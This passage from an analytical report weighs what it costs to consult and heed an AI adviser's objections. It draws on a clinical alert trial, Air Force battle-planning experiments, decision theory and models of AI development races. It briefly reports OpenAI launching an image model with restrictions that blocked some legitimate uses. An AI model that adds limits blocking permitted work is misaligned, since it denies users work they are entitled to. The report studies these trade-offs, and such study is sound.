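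The panel also judged whether each clinician had been justified in following the advice as far as they did. In 716 of the 1,000 cases, it said no. Taken alone, this could mean that clinicians trusted the AI too much or too little. The counts in the trial's flow diagram settle the question, because they add up to the published totals in only one way:

| What the clinician did with the advice | Cases | Not justified, according to the panel |
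|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 15 (8%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 487 (85%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 214 (92%) |

Nearly all the panel's criticism was of clinicians who followed an alert only partly or not at all. The panel thought the adviser was mostly right and that clinicians mostly heeded it too little, even though reading the alert took almost no time.

A clinician who accepted three suggestions out of four could still fall into the unjustified group for not following the fourth, so the verdict doesn't mean that 72% of these patients came to harm, or even that they got bad treatment overall. The reviewers also judged only from the records, while a clinician may know that a patient can't pay for a test or that an alert is mistaken. In the first study, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting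 and couldn't keep tablets down.

Advice can also meet the standards of good practice without preventing any harm in a particular case. In the first study, about 40% of the visits without AI Consult ended with a red alert that the clinician never saw. Only 4.3% of the patients in that group who answered the telephone were not feeling better. Even if all of them had come from visits with hidden alerts, about nine in ten patients with such an alert would still have recovered or improved. Many red alerts may have been false alarms, even though a panel of doctors would have endorsed them. But "feeling better" is a crude test, because a patient can feel better with untreated anaemia, and needless antibiotics help breed resistant bacteria that infect other people.

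### Battle plans in seconds

The US Air Force has compared AI systems directly with people in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, DASH-2, developers had two weeks to build tools that recommend which weapons to use against which targets. Major General Robert Claude said that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). That makes the AI about 400 times faster per plan. The programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, said that the machines' recommendations came 16 times faster (Collins, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, 2026), so the size of the advantage evidently depends on what is measured.

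The accounts also differ on how many of the AI's plans were viable. Claude said that not all of them were, and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own release by Henley, describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. It adds that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Both descriptions could be true if the staff's own plans were often flawed.

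Subtle errors take a person longest to find. Two of the companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Checking one company's solutions at one minute each would take a person more than 100 hours. The tools can rank their recommendations so that nobody has to read them all, but then the person relies on the ranking.

In the third experiment, DASH-3, the tools planned more complicated operations, such as protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Staff took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

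Ohlund qualified this comparison heavily in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under stress, and one participant was an enlisted airman with only two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, which the software retained but people forgot. The 97% figure comes from a single tool, whose developers had reformatted all the data and rewritten the briefing for their system. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing a plan that units can carry out, so the 18 minutes saved there are weak evidence of how long the whole process would take. The Air Force has since reported faster decisions from another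 battle management experiment (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*).

Unlike AI Consult, these tools propose options for the officer to pick from, rather than examining a plan the officer has already chosen and advising against it. The experiments therefore support the claim that an AI can contribute to a complicated decision within seconds, but they contain no figures on how officers respond to objections. Heeding an objection requires an officer to give something up, not just to prefer another plan to the machine's.

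### A warning that recommends nothing

A signal can slow people down even when there is nothing to read. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*, by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at critical moments. In others, it flagged those moments as important without suggesting a move, and in the rest, the players had no help.

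Players who were given a move tended to play it quickly. Their immediate decision improved most, but afterwards they made more mistakes and took longer over their moves. One admitted that he or she had become lazy and trusted the signals without calculating. Warnings without a suggested move made players slow down and think, which improved that move and the ones that followed, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*. These warnings gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move. Novices gained less from them.

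In this report's terms, the bare warning had almost no consultation delay and worked entirely through review time. It was weaker than an objection because it didn't claim that any particular move was bad. A business that wanted to minimize the time its adviser took up might prefer plain instructions, but this evidence suggests it could then make worse decisions when the adviser offers nothing. The article doesn't report how much longer players thought, so the added time can't be weighed against the benefit. In a game with a short clock, a player who thinks longer could run out of time and lose despite having the better position.

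### Human counsellors and approval boards

Research on human advisers does not show that advice generally slows decisions. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), the management researcher Kathleen Eisenhardt compared how executives in eight microcomputer firms made strategic decisions. The fast teams used more information than the slow ones and considered more alternatives at once. They also tended to rely on an experienced counsellor, usually a senior colleague who acted as a sounding board early on and could quickly identify what was wrong with an idea. Slow teams more often lacked such a person.

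The sample was only eight firms in one industry, and good managers may both decide quickly and attract good advisers. Still, a late decision could ruin a firm in this market, and the firms that decided quickly did not save time by seeking less advice.

A different kind of check, requiring an outside body such as a change advisory board to approve significant changes before they go live, does seem to slow organisations down. DORA, a research programme that surveys software professionals about how they release their code, reported in 2019 that organisations with this requirement were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers in delivering software. It found no evidence that the approvals made changes less likely to fail. These are survey answers, and the boards may not have caused the slowness, because companies with a history of failures may be more likely to set them up.

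A counsellor knows the business, is available the same day and can only advise. A board is often separate from the work and meets on a schedule, and changes wait for its approval. AI Consult is like the counsellor because it follows the visit as it happens and can't stop a prescription. If a company held its AI's comments for a weekly committee, it could wait up to seven days to act on advice the AI gave in seconds.

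### Nobody gained when someone else heeded

In these trials, heeding a warning never gave an advantage to a rival who had ignored a similar one. A clinician who went back to check a child's oxygen lost some minutes, but no other clinician gained from the delay. The Air Force staff worked under time pressure in a simulation, but their tools raised no objections. Chess players do have an opponent, but the better move also helps them win. Eisenhardt's firms competed, but she studied how they reached decisions, not what they lost by dropping a plan on a counsellor's advice.

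The Penda data offer one hint that clinics may lose patients to competitors by following an AI adviser's warnings. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, against 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. They attribute the difference to patients judging a visit partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. They made this comparison after the fact, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the explanation is right, a clinician who heeds a red alert and withholds a needless antibiotic makes the patient slightly more likely to go to another clinic or pharmacy, which may have no such adviser.

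## What it costs to follow an adviser's objection

The cost of following an objection depends on how much the principal stood to gain from the action it gave up and how much harm that action might have done. If a clinician at a Penda clinic withholds an antibiotic because of an adviser's objection, and the clinic loses the patient as a result, a faster adviser would not have prevented the loss.

### The value of the action given up

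Suppose the developer with six months and one rival wants to connect its new model to the company's computer systems, and its adviser objects. If all goes well, the step brings the developer a gain of *G*. With probability π something goes wrong, and the developer then gains nothing and loses *L*. Averaged over the two outcomes, the step is worth (1 − π)*G* − π*L* to the developer. If it drops the step, it gives up that amount:

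Cost of heeding = (1 − π)*G* − π*L*

*G* and *L* are in the same units, such as thousands of dollars, and *L* covers only the developer's own losses. The probability π is the developer's best estimate after hearing the objection, so a warning from a reliable adviser raises π and lowers the cost of following the objection. A negative cost means the developer does better by dropping the step.

The formula assumes that harm wipes out the gain. When it doesn't, for instance because customers pay before anyone notices a fault, the cost of following the objection rises to *G* − π*L*.

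### Who would bear the harm

If a step has a 90% chance of gaining a developer 100 and a 10% chance of causing harm that costs the developer 2,000, its expected value is 90 − 200 = −110. Heeding an objection to the step therefore saves the developer 110 on average, and the developer should welcome the objection out of self-interest alone. However, a rival that takes the same gamble will avoid the harm nine times in ten and may win the race by luck.

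Suppose failure would cost the developer only 500. The step is then worth 90 − 50 = 40 to the developer, so heeding the objection costs 40. If nobody else were at risk, the developer would be right to go ahead. But if failure would also cost other people 2,000, their expected loss is 200, and the step leaves the world as a whole worse off by 160. Heeding the objection protects those people but leaves the developer 40 poorer, even if the developer fully agrees with it.

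With these losses, the step is bad for the world if the chance of harm is above about 4%, but bad for the developer only if it is above about 17%. Between those two figures, a selfish developer and a conscientious one make different choices from the same advice. They disagree about whose losses count, so better forecasts won't make them choose alike, but a law that made the developer pay for harm to others could. If the developer had to cover only a fifth of the others' 2,000, its own loss would rise from 500 to 900 and the step would be worth nothing to it. This works only if the developer could pay, which is doubtful for a small company and a very large disaster.

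The rival's behaviour affects how much good the developer's sacrifice does. Suppose the rival takes a similar step, with a separate 10% chance of causing the same harm to others. The chance of harm is 19% if both act and 10% if only the rival does, so the developer's restraint still spares others an expected harm of 180. But if both steps would fail for the same underlying reason, and the harm would be no worse if it happened twice, the developer gives up 40 and spares others nothing, so "someone else will do it anyway" is a good excuse only in this second case.

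An objection can also be a false alarm, meaning the step would have gone well. Dropping the step then gives up the full gain of 100 and prevents no loss. With a 10% chance of harm, this happens nine times in ten, even when the objection was worth heeding. Over ten such steps, where harm would bring a private loss of 2,000, a developer that always heeds the objection gives up, on average, 900 in gains to avoid one such loss. So a false alarm is not necessarily bad advice. But the developer sees the lost gains every time and hardly ever sees the disaster it avoided, because the step was never taken.

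### Why rare dangers produce so many false alarms

Even an accurate adviser will raise mostly false alarms if real danger is rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposals are dangerous, meaning they would certainly cause harm, and the rest are harmless. The adviser objects to 90% of the dangerous proposals and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser objects | 18 | 49 | 67 |
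| Adviser does not object | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 objections, 49 are false, or nearly three in four. The adviser rarely objects to a harmless proposal, but harmless proposals outnumber dangerous ones 49 to 1.

An objection raises the chance that a proposal is dangerous from 2% to 27%. Most objections are still false alarms, so a manager who works through them could easily conclude that the adviser is useless. But if each harmless proposal would earn the developer 100 and each disaster would cost it 500, following every objection without review gives up 4,900 in gains and avoids 9,000 in losses, leaving the developer 4,100 ahead. The developer would lose by following every objection if its own loss from a disaster were below about 270, however much others would suffer.

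When dangers are rarer, a larger share of the adviser's objections are false. If only 2 proposals in 1,000 are dangerous, the same adviser raises about 52 objections, of which 50 are false. Following all of them is then worthwhile only if each disaster would cost the developer more than about 2,800. The worst accidents in a field are usually the rarest, so a principal may hear many false warnings about them before a true one.

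Catching more of the dangers would hardly change the proportion of objections that are false alarms. In the original example, if the adviser caught all 20 dangerous proposals, 49 of its 69 objections would still be false. If it instead flagged only 1% of the harmless proposals, about 10 of its 28 objections would be false.

If reviewers could perfectly separate the true warnings from the false ones among all 67 objections, the developer would recover the 4,900 it gives up by following every objection, or about 73 per objection. It should therefore review an objection if two days of investigation cost less than 73, and otherwise drop the flagged proposal without debate. Real reviewers make mistakes, so a real review is worth less than 73.

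### Dropping, postponing and repairing

So far, following an objection has meant dropping the step altogether, but a principal can also postpone or change it, as Ana could in her ice-cream shop. Giving up the second counter would have cost her the whole summer's extra trade, not just one Saturday's takings.

In general, the cost of heeding an objection is the value of the original action minus the value of whatever replaces it. When the principal drops the action, the replacement is worth zero, which gives the formula above. The table compares several responses to one objection, keeping the gain of 100, the 10% chance of harm, the private loss of 500 and the loss to others of 2,000. The reduced gains and risks are assumptions.

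| Response | Gain if all goes well | Chance of harm | Value to the developer | Cost of heeding | Value to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | 10% | 40 | none | −160 |
| Drop the step | 0 | 0% | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Wait a month, repair nothing | 90 | 10% | 31 | 9 | −169 |
| Repair the fault, finish a month late | 90 | 2% | 78 | −38 | 38 |
| Repair the fault, lose half the gain to the rival | 50 | 2% | 39 | 1 | −1 |
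| Give the model restricted access | 60 | 1% | 54 | −14 | 34 |

Following an objection loses the developer 40 if it drops the step, but saves it 38 if it instead spends a month on work that removes most of the danger. A pause helps only if someone uses it to learn or repair something, because waiting alone loses part of the developer's gain and leaves the risk the same.

Repairing the fault is worthwhile as long as the delay destroys less than about half the gain. A month's delay probably destroys much less than that in a market where customers can switch later, but it may destroy nearly all of the gain in a contest where the first to finish takes everything. If the repair is off the critical path, the developer keeps the full gain and saves 48. A developer that considers only stopping or carrying on may therefore greatly overestimate how much it would lose by being cautious.

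### Good's argument for free information

Following an objection can do some harm, but merely hearing one may not. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that a rational person never has a reason to refuse free information. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a racehorse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof and finds a forerunner of it in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also proved a similar result in a note he never published.

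The proof needs four premises:

- The decision-maker has coherent preferences, which means that she always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by her own lights, and expected utility is its average, weighted by her probabilities.
- She learns correctly. If she hears an answer, her new probability for each hypothesis is the one she had previously assigned to it on the supposition of that answer, and she knows in advance that she will update this way.
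- The information costs her nothing.
- Asking the question changes neither the facts she is uncertain about nor what each act would yield.

Let *P*(*Hᵢ*) be her probability for hypothesis *i*, and *uᵢⱼ* the utility of act *j* if that hypothesis is true. If she acts at once, she picks the single act with the highest average:

Acting at once = maxⱼ Σᵢ *P*(*Hᵢ*) *uᵢⱼ*

If she first asks a question with possible answers *E₁*, *E₂* and so on, she can pick a different act after each answer:

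Asking first = Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ *P*(*Hᵢ*) *P*(*Eₖ* | *Hᵢ*) *uᵢⱼ*

The probabilities of the answers add up to one, so she can split the value of acting at once into the same pieces, one for each answer. Acting at once means using the same act in every piece, but if she asks first she can choose the best act for each answer. The total for asking first can't be lower, because she can still do what she would have done without the advice. It is higher unless one act is best whatever the answer.

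Suppose the developer is considering 1,000 steps, each with a 10% chance of causing harm. A harmless step brings a gain of 100, and a harmful one brings a private loss of 500. Without an adviser, the developer takes every step and earns an average of 40 per step. With an adviser that catches 90% of the harmful steps and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it drops the 135 flagged steps and takes the other 865, of which 10 cause harm. Its average across all 1,000 steps rises to 80.5, so the advice is worth 40.5 per step.

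A much worse adviser might catch only 30% of the dangerous steps and wrongly flag 20% of the harmless ones. A flagged step then has a 14% chance of harm, still low enough that going ahead is profitable. A rational developer therefore ignores the objection and earns 40, the same as without the advice.

Under the premises of Good's theorem, a principal that cares only about itself never loses on average by heeding objections, because it heeds an objection when that is the better bet and ignores it otherwise. A principal that satisfies these premises can expect caution to leave it worse off on balance only if it wants to protect someone else.

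The guarantee holds only on average, so a particular piece of advice may still be a false alarm. It also covers only what the decision-maker values. Suppose the developer avoids a step because it believes it would lose 2,000 if the step failed. Its adviser then points out that a contract shifts 1,500 of that loss to customers. The developer now goes ahead and gains 40 on average, but the customers lose 150 on average, so advice that was free, correct and useful to the developer causes an overall net loss of 110.

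### Costly advice and poor judgement

The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rejects the usual conclusion that informed decisions are always at least as good in expectation as uninformed ones, calling it "clearly false". It examines the proof's premises, each of which can fail in practice.

Consulting a real adviser always takes some time or other resources, so the principal should consult only if the expected improvement outweighs what the consultation and any review use up. In the example with the good adviser, the improvement is 40.5 per step, which is more than the whole value of acting without advice, so a few minutes of delay would rarely outweigh it. The delay could easily outweigh the improvement for a trading firm that has only microseconds to act, or for an agent that has already asked thousands of times whether it may open a file.

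People also misjudge advice. If a manager treats the weak adviser as an authority and drops everything it flags, the developer earns an average of 37 per step, compared with 40 if nobody had asked. The loss comes from the manager's judgment rather than the information, which a better judge would have ignored. A manager can also lose by trusting the adviser's silence too much, for example if she cancels her engineers' own tests because it raised no objection.

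People who give too little weight to good advice lose less, because they end up about where they would have been without an adviser. The panel that reviewed Penda's red alerts mostly found this error. But a company that pays for an adviser, waits for its answers and then ignores the good ones has spent money and time for no benefit.

### When rivals know who listens

Consulting an adviser can change what a rival does, whereas buying a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* notes that competitors are part of the decision-maker's environment and may respond to attempts to learn more. If they do, Good's fourth premise fails.

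The economist Thomas Schelling analysed one such situation, brinkmanship, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In brinkmanship, one side deliberately creates a shared danger that neither side fully controls, hoping the other will back down first. Suppose the developer and its rival are both close to releasing a risky model, and each can press on or hold back. The first number in each cell is the developer's payoff and the second is the rival's.

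| | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 60, 60 | 20, 100 |
| Developer presses on | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

If the rival knows the developer heeds its adviser's warnings about this danger, the rival presses on and gets 100, while the developer holds back and gets 20. If the rival instead believes the developer will press on whatever anyone tells it, the rival does better to hold back, and the developer gets 100. A reputation for listening leaves the developer 80 worse off here, even if the advice is free, instant and correct.

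This is a serious argument against being seen to take advice, but a poor one for refusing it. If both companies refuse to hear warnings, both go ahead and get nothing, whereas two cautious companies would get 60 each. The bluff also works only if the rival is paying attention to the danger.

Learning about its rival can hurt the developer in a similar way. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, point out that if moving first is an advantage, the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move. If the adviser tells the developer that the rival has irrevocably pressed on, the developer can do no better than accept 20. Had the rival known that the developer couldn't see its move, it would have had less reason to expect the developer to give way.

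In both examples, the damage comes from what the rival knows about the developer. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, proved that a player who alone becomes better informed can't be worse off in equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own plan. His proof treats having the information and lacking it as two situations within one larger game. He argued that this is the proper comparison, and that the standard claim that extra information can lower a player's payoff rests on comparing two different games. A principal therefore has much less to fear from advice its rivals don't know about. A company can keep its consultations private fairly easily, but a habit of cancelling launches is harder to hide.

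Keeping the adviser secret also has a disadvantage. If the rival would hold back on condition that the developer does the same, the developer wants the rival to know about the adviser, because mutual restraint is worth 60 to each of them.

Whether more information helps depends on how far the players' interests conflict. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997) gives examples in which information helps every player, only the one who receives it, only the one who doesn't, or nobody. It found that only zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, are free of these surprises, and only when the players share the same beliefs. *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1999) identified another safe class, in which full information would allow a single outcome that is best for everyone.

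A race purely for market share is close to zero-sum, so an adviser should rarely hurt the company that consults it. If the race could also end in disaster for both sides, they share an interest in avoiding it but still disagree about who should give way, so the race is no longer zero-sum. Good's guarantee is therefore least reliable in races with a large shared danger, where warnings matter most.

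A player who knows more about the underlying facts may also be less sure what the other side will do. In *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, Awaya and Krishna (2020) studied global games, in which players have different and imperfect information about the facts that determine their payoffs. They showed that the better-informed player can end up with a lower payoff than a poorly informed rival. An adviser that reports accurately on a model's flaws may therefore be of limited help if the decision depends on whether the rival has noticed them.

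### Advice to a whole market

Competitors might all consult the same AI system. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) considered a "maven", an outsider who has information that matters to the players of a game but does not play. By choosing what to tell the players, the maven can make certain outcomes the game's only equilibrium. The size of the set of such outcomes measures the maven's power to manipulate the game. An AI company whose model advised two competing developers might acquire some of this power. If it warned only one of them about a danger they both faced, it could influence which of them held back.

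Advice can also be worth buying for one person without doing any good overall. Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) imagines a community of identical people who own claims to next year's corn. There is a 60% chance that the harvest will be good and each person will get 200 units, and a 40% chance that it will be bad and each will get 80. They can trade the claims in advance, but they can't change the harvest. One person learns privately that the harvest will be good. He sells his claims on bad-harvest corn, which only he knows to be worthless, and uses the money to buy another 133 units of good-harvest corn, so he gains at his neighbours' expense. If everyone hears the news, prices adjust at once and nobody gains.

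Public news can do harm if it comes too early. Suppose that one farmer does well in wet years and another in dry years. Before they know the weather, both would agree to share their crops as insurance against a bad year. Once a wet year is forecast, the farmer who does well in wet years has no reason to agree. Hirshleifer showed that cautious people in this position would pay to keep the news from coming out before they had traded. He added that information has social value when people can use it to change what they produce, and that this value has to be weighed against the lost insurance.

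These are markets rather than races, but a similar problem could arise between AI developers. Two companies that don't know which is ahead might agree to a joint pause, since either could be the one that benefits. If their advisers first told them which was ahead, the leader might refuse.

If companies buy advice for their own benefit, they will probably buy too much of the kind that helps them outguess competitors, which, like Hirshleifer's forecast, is worth more to its owner than to society. They will probably also buy too little advice that warns them about harming others, because an objection that protects strangers is worth more to society than to the principal.

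### Where the costs fall among Leike's alignment taxes

AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up to make an AI system safe. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided it into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax makes the finished system worse at something customers want. A development tax is the money, computing power and staff time that the safety work requires. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had drawn a similar distinction between competing on performance, cost and date.

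Consulting an adviser and heeding it can each incur any of these taxes:

| Tax | From consulting | From heeding |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The product stops to ask an adviser while a customer waits | The developer removes or restricts a feature |
| Development | The developer pays for the adviser and for staff to review objections | Engineers repair the fault |
| Time-to-deployment | Questions and review hold up the critical path | The release waits for the repair |

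Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. He measured this tax by the extra computing a safer model needs to match the original. If the safer model has to produce two answers and pick the better one every time, the tax is 100%. An agent that waits for an adviser before each of its 5,000 steps takes eleven times as long as one that doesn't, which few customers would accept. The developer that asks 200 questions while building its model does not pass this kind of delay on to its customers.

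Taxes on development and release are often easier to reduce. Leike put the cost of developing InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, at very roughly 5 to 20% of the cost of GPT-3, the model it was built on. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, but by 2022 OpenAI could do it in three because it could reuse much of the data and code. He warned that such savings wouldn't continue automatically, because more capable models would eventually need new methods. Similarly, after a developer repairs a fault in response to an objection, later repairs of that kind may take less work, until it meets a fault it doesn't understand.

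An example in Leike's essay resembles the loss that can come from following an adviser's objection. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used. Leike cautioned that this was only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways.

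An abandoned project doesn't fit in the table, because all three taxes apply only when the developer eventually releases something. The cost of abandoning a project is the whole value of the action, as in the formula. The taxes also leave out the harm that caution prevents, so they will overstate the cost of following an objection whenever the developer would have suffered some of that harm itself.

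A tax can also be negative. According to Leike, people who compared answers to typical prompts preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The comparison didn't account for refusals of legitimate requests, but it suggests that some safety work has a net benefit, like an objection that saves the principal 110.

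## Which cost loses a race: models and an experiment

The developer with six months and one rival can lose time by asking its adviser, reviewing the answers or acting on them. In a race, each delay matters only as much as it lowers the developer's chance of releasing first. A few lost days may not decide who releases first, because neither company can predict exactly when it will finish.

### From days lost to a chance of winning

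Suppose both companies plan to finish on the same day, but each one's actual finish date follows a bell curve centered on that day, with a standard deviation of 30 working days. Each company then finishes within 30 working days of its plan about two times in three. If the two dates vary independently, the gap between them also follows a bell curve. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, so its standard deviation is √(30² + 30²), or 42.4 working days.

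A developer that loses *d* days still wins if luck gives it more than *d* days on the rival:

Chance of winning = Φ(−*d* / 42.4)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With no delay the chance is 50%, and each of the first few days of delay lowers it by a little under one percentage point.

| What the developer does | Working days lost | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
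| Never consults | 0 | 50% |
| Asks and reads, mostly in the background | 0.5 | 49.5% |
| Asks and reads, with every decision on the critical path | 1.5 | 48.6% |
| Reviews ten objections | 20 | 32% |
| Heeds three objections, with a month of repairs for each | 63 | 7% |

The delays of 1.5 and 20 days come from the project's time budget, and a month counts as 21 working days. If each repair took three weeks, repairs would take 45 working days in total and the developer's chance of winning would be 14%. Each row shows one delay on its own. A developer that lost 1.5 days to consulting the adviser, 20 to review and 63 to repairs would win about 2% of the time.

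### When the order changes

The amount of uncertainty changes the size of these penalties but not their order, because a longer delay always does more harm than a shorter one. If each company could predict its date to within about 5 days, the day and a half of asking would lower the developer's chance of winning to 42%, and the 20 days of review would lower it to almost zero. With a standard deviation of 90 days, asking would lower the chance to 49.5%, review to 44%, and the 63 days of repairs to 31%.

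Uncertainty helps a slower company win only if it affects the two companies differently. If both are waiting for the same shipment of chips, a late delivery holds up both and doesn't help the developer catch up. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two finishing dates, the gap has a standard deviation of only 13 days, and a developer that spends 20 days on review has a 7% chance of finishing first.

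The order changes when the delays themselves change:

- If the developer heeds one objection and the repair takes two weeks, it loses 10 days and keeps a 41% chance. Review then does more damage than heeding.
- If reviewers can settle each of the ten objections in an hour, review takes less time than asking and reading.
- If the developer holds 30 critical decisions for a weekly committee, each waits 2.5 working days on average. That adds up to 75 days and leaves a 4% chance, so consulting costs more than three month-long repairs.
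- If engineers can make all the repairs off the critical path, heeding costs no days at all.

A lead leaves a developer more time for caution. A developer 60 working days ahead starts with a 92% chance of winning. That chance is still 83% after 20 days of review, but it is 47% after 63 days of repairs.

The prize for coming second matters too. If the winner gets 60% of the market and the loser 40%, a fall in the developer's chance of winning from 50% to 7% lowers its expected share from 50% to about 41%, a serious loss but one that most companies could survive.

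### A model in which any lead wins

Some models of AI races treat small delays much more harshly. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, imagined two companies that each need to complete *W* steps to dominate some field of AI. In every round, a company makes one of two choices:

- SAFE: it pays a precaution cost *c* and advances one step.
- UNSAFE: it pays nothing and advances *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. A company that always chooses UNSAFE finishes in *W*/*s* rounds, but with probability *pᵣ* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. A company that chooses UNSAFE half the time runs half this risk.

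Each round also yields a benefit *b* from product sales, which the companies share in proportion to their speed. The first company to finish takes the final prize *B*, and companies that tie split it. The original model includes a chance that customers discover the unsafe behaviour and reject the product. The table below leaves out that chance, as *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) did.

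The figures use the original paper's values of *W* = 100, *B* = 10,000, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and a 60% risk of disaster. A speed of 1.01 represents a rival that saves only the 1% of project time spent asking and reading. A speed of 1.5 roughly represents a rival that skips the three month-long repairs, which would lengthen a project from 130 working days to 193.

| Own choice, against rival's choice | Average payoff per round | *s* = 1.01 | *s* = 1.5 |
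|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE against SAFE | *B*/2*W* + *b*/2 − *c* | 51 | 51 |
| SAFE against UNSAFE | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| UNSAFE against SAFE | (1 − *pᵣ*)(*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) | 41.2 | 61.0 |
| UNSAFE against UNSAFE | (1 − *pᵣ*)(*sB*/2*W* + *b*/2) | 21.0 | 30.8 |

A safe company earns 51 per round if its rival is equally fast. If the rival is 1% faster, the safe company earns 0.99, because it gets none of the prize. If the rival is 50% faster, it earns 0.60. So in this model a trivial delay loses the prize just as a long one does. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) state explicitly in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* that the unsafe company receives the full prize and the safe one keeps only its benefits from each round.

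At a speed of 1.5, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a higher payoff from UNSAFE whatever its rival does, though both would do better if they both chose SAFE. At a speed of 1.01, each does best by matching its rival, so if both choose SAFE, neither has a reason to switch.

### Why safe companies die out

Han and colleagues then placed 100 such companies in a simulated population, where companies tend to copy those that earn more. When the prize is large and the race short, the results depend on two levels of disaster risk. Companies are better off on average if everyone is safe when

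*pᵣ* > 1 − 1/*s*

but imitation favours safety only when

*pᵣ* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

For a speed of 1.5, these levels are 33% and 78%. Between them, the population drifts towards recklessness although everyone would earn more by being careful. For a speed barely above 1, the levels are almost zero and 67%, so companies accept up to a 67% chance of disaster for almost no gain in speed.

The 3 in the formula comes from the rule for sharing the prize. Suppose a company meets one safe rival and one unsafe rival. An unsafe company wins a whole prize against the safe rival and half a prize against the unsafe one, for a total of one and a half. A safe company wins half a prize against the safe rival and nothing against the unsafe one. The unsafe company therefore wins three times as much, before accounting for the risk of disaster and its faster finish. With five competing teams and a speed of 1.5, the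 upper level rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one reckless team.

Unsafe behaviour still prevails in a short race when some companies start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Cimpeanu and colleagues found much less unsafe behaviour when a few companies compete with many others and most compete with only a few. In very long races, the income from each round outweighs the distant prize, and safe companies generally do well. They can be too cautious, though, since taking a small risk would sometimes leave everyone better off.

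### Whether real races are this sharp

Some real races come close to the model. In the London share races, microseconds determine the order of finish, and a patent office may give an exclusive right to whoever files first. But a large first prize is not enough to make every delay decisive. The calculation for the two developers also gave everything to the winner, yet half a day's delay lowered the chance of winning by half a percentage point. Delay matters more in the model because its companies advance at fixed speeds, so bad luck can never slow the faster one.

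With uncertain finishing dates in the payoff table, the better choice depends on how much faster the unsafe company is. If it is 1% faster, a safe company competing with it wins 48.6% of the time and earns about 50 per round instead of 0.99. The unsafe company's payoff against a safe one falls from 41 to about 22, and SAFE becomes the better choice against either kind of rival. If the unsafe company is 50% faster, the safe company wins only 7% of the time and earns about 7, while the unsafe one earns about 57. UNSAFE is then still the better choice against either kind of rival.

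Even this comparison makes consultation look better than it is, because it assumes that the safe company gets full protection from disaster by spending 1% of its time. Han and colleagues treat all precautions as a single choice, so their model doesn't separate consulting an adviser from following its objections. A company that asks, reads the objection and carries on anyway is slightly delayed and still faces the full risk of disaster. Against a rival that never asks, it would lose the entire prize under the model's rule, but only about 3% of its expected earnings if finishing dates are uncertain. The model is therefore good evidence that following objections can be ruinous in a race, but poor evidence that the delay from consulting an adviser can be.

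The model's payoffs also leave out people outside the race, who might have the most to lose. In one version, a disaster takes away the safe rival's earnings as well, but this hardly changes the results in short races, where the safe rival has almost no earnings to lose.

### An experiment with people

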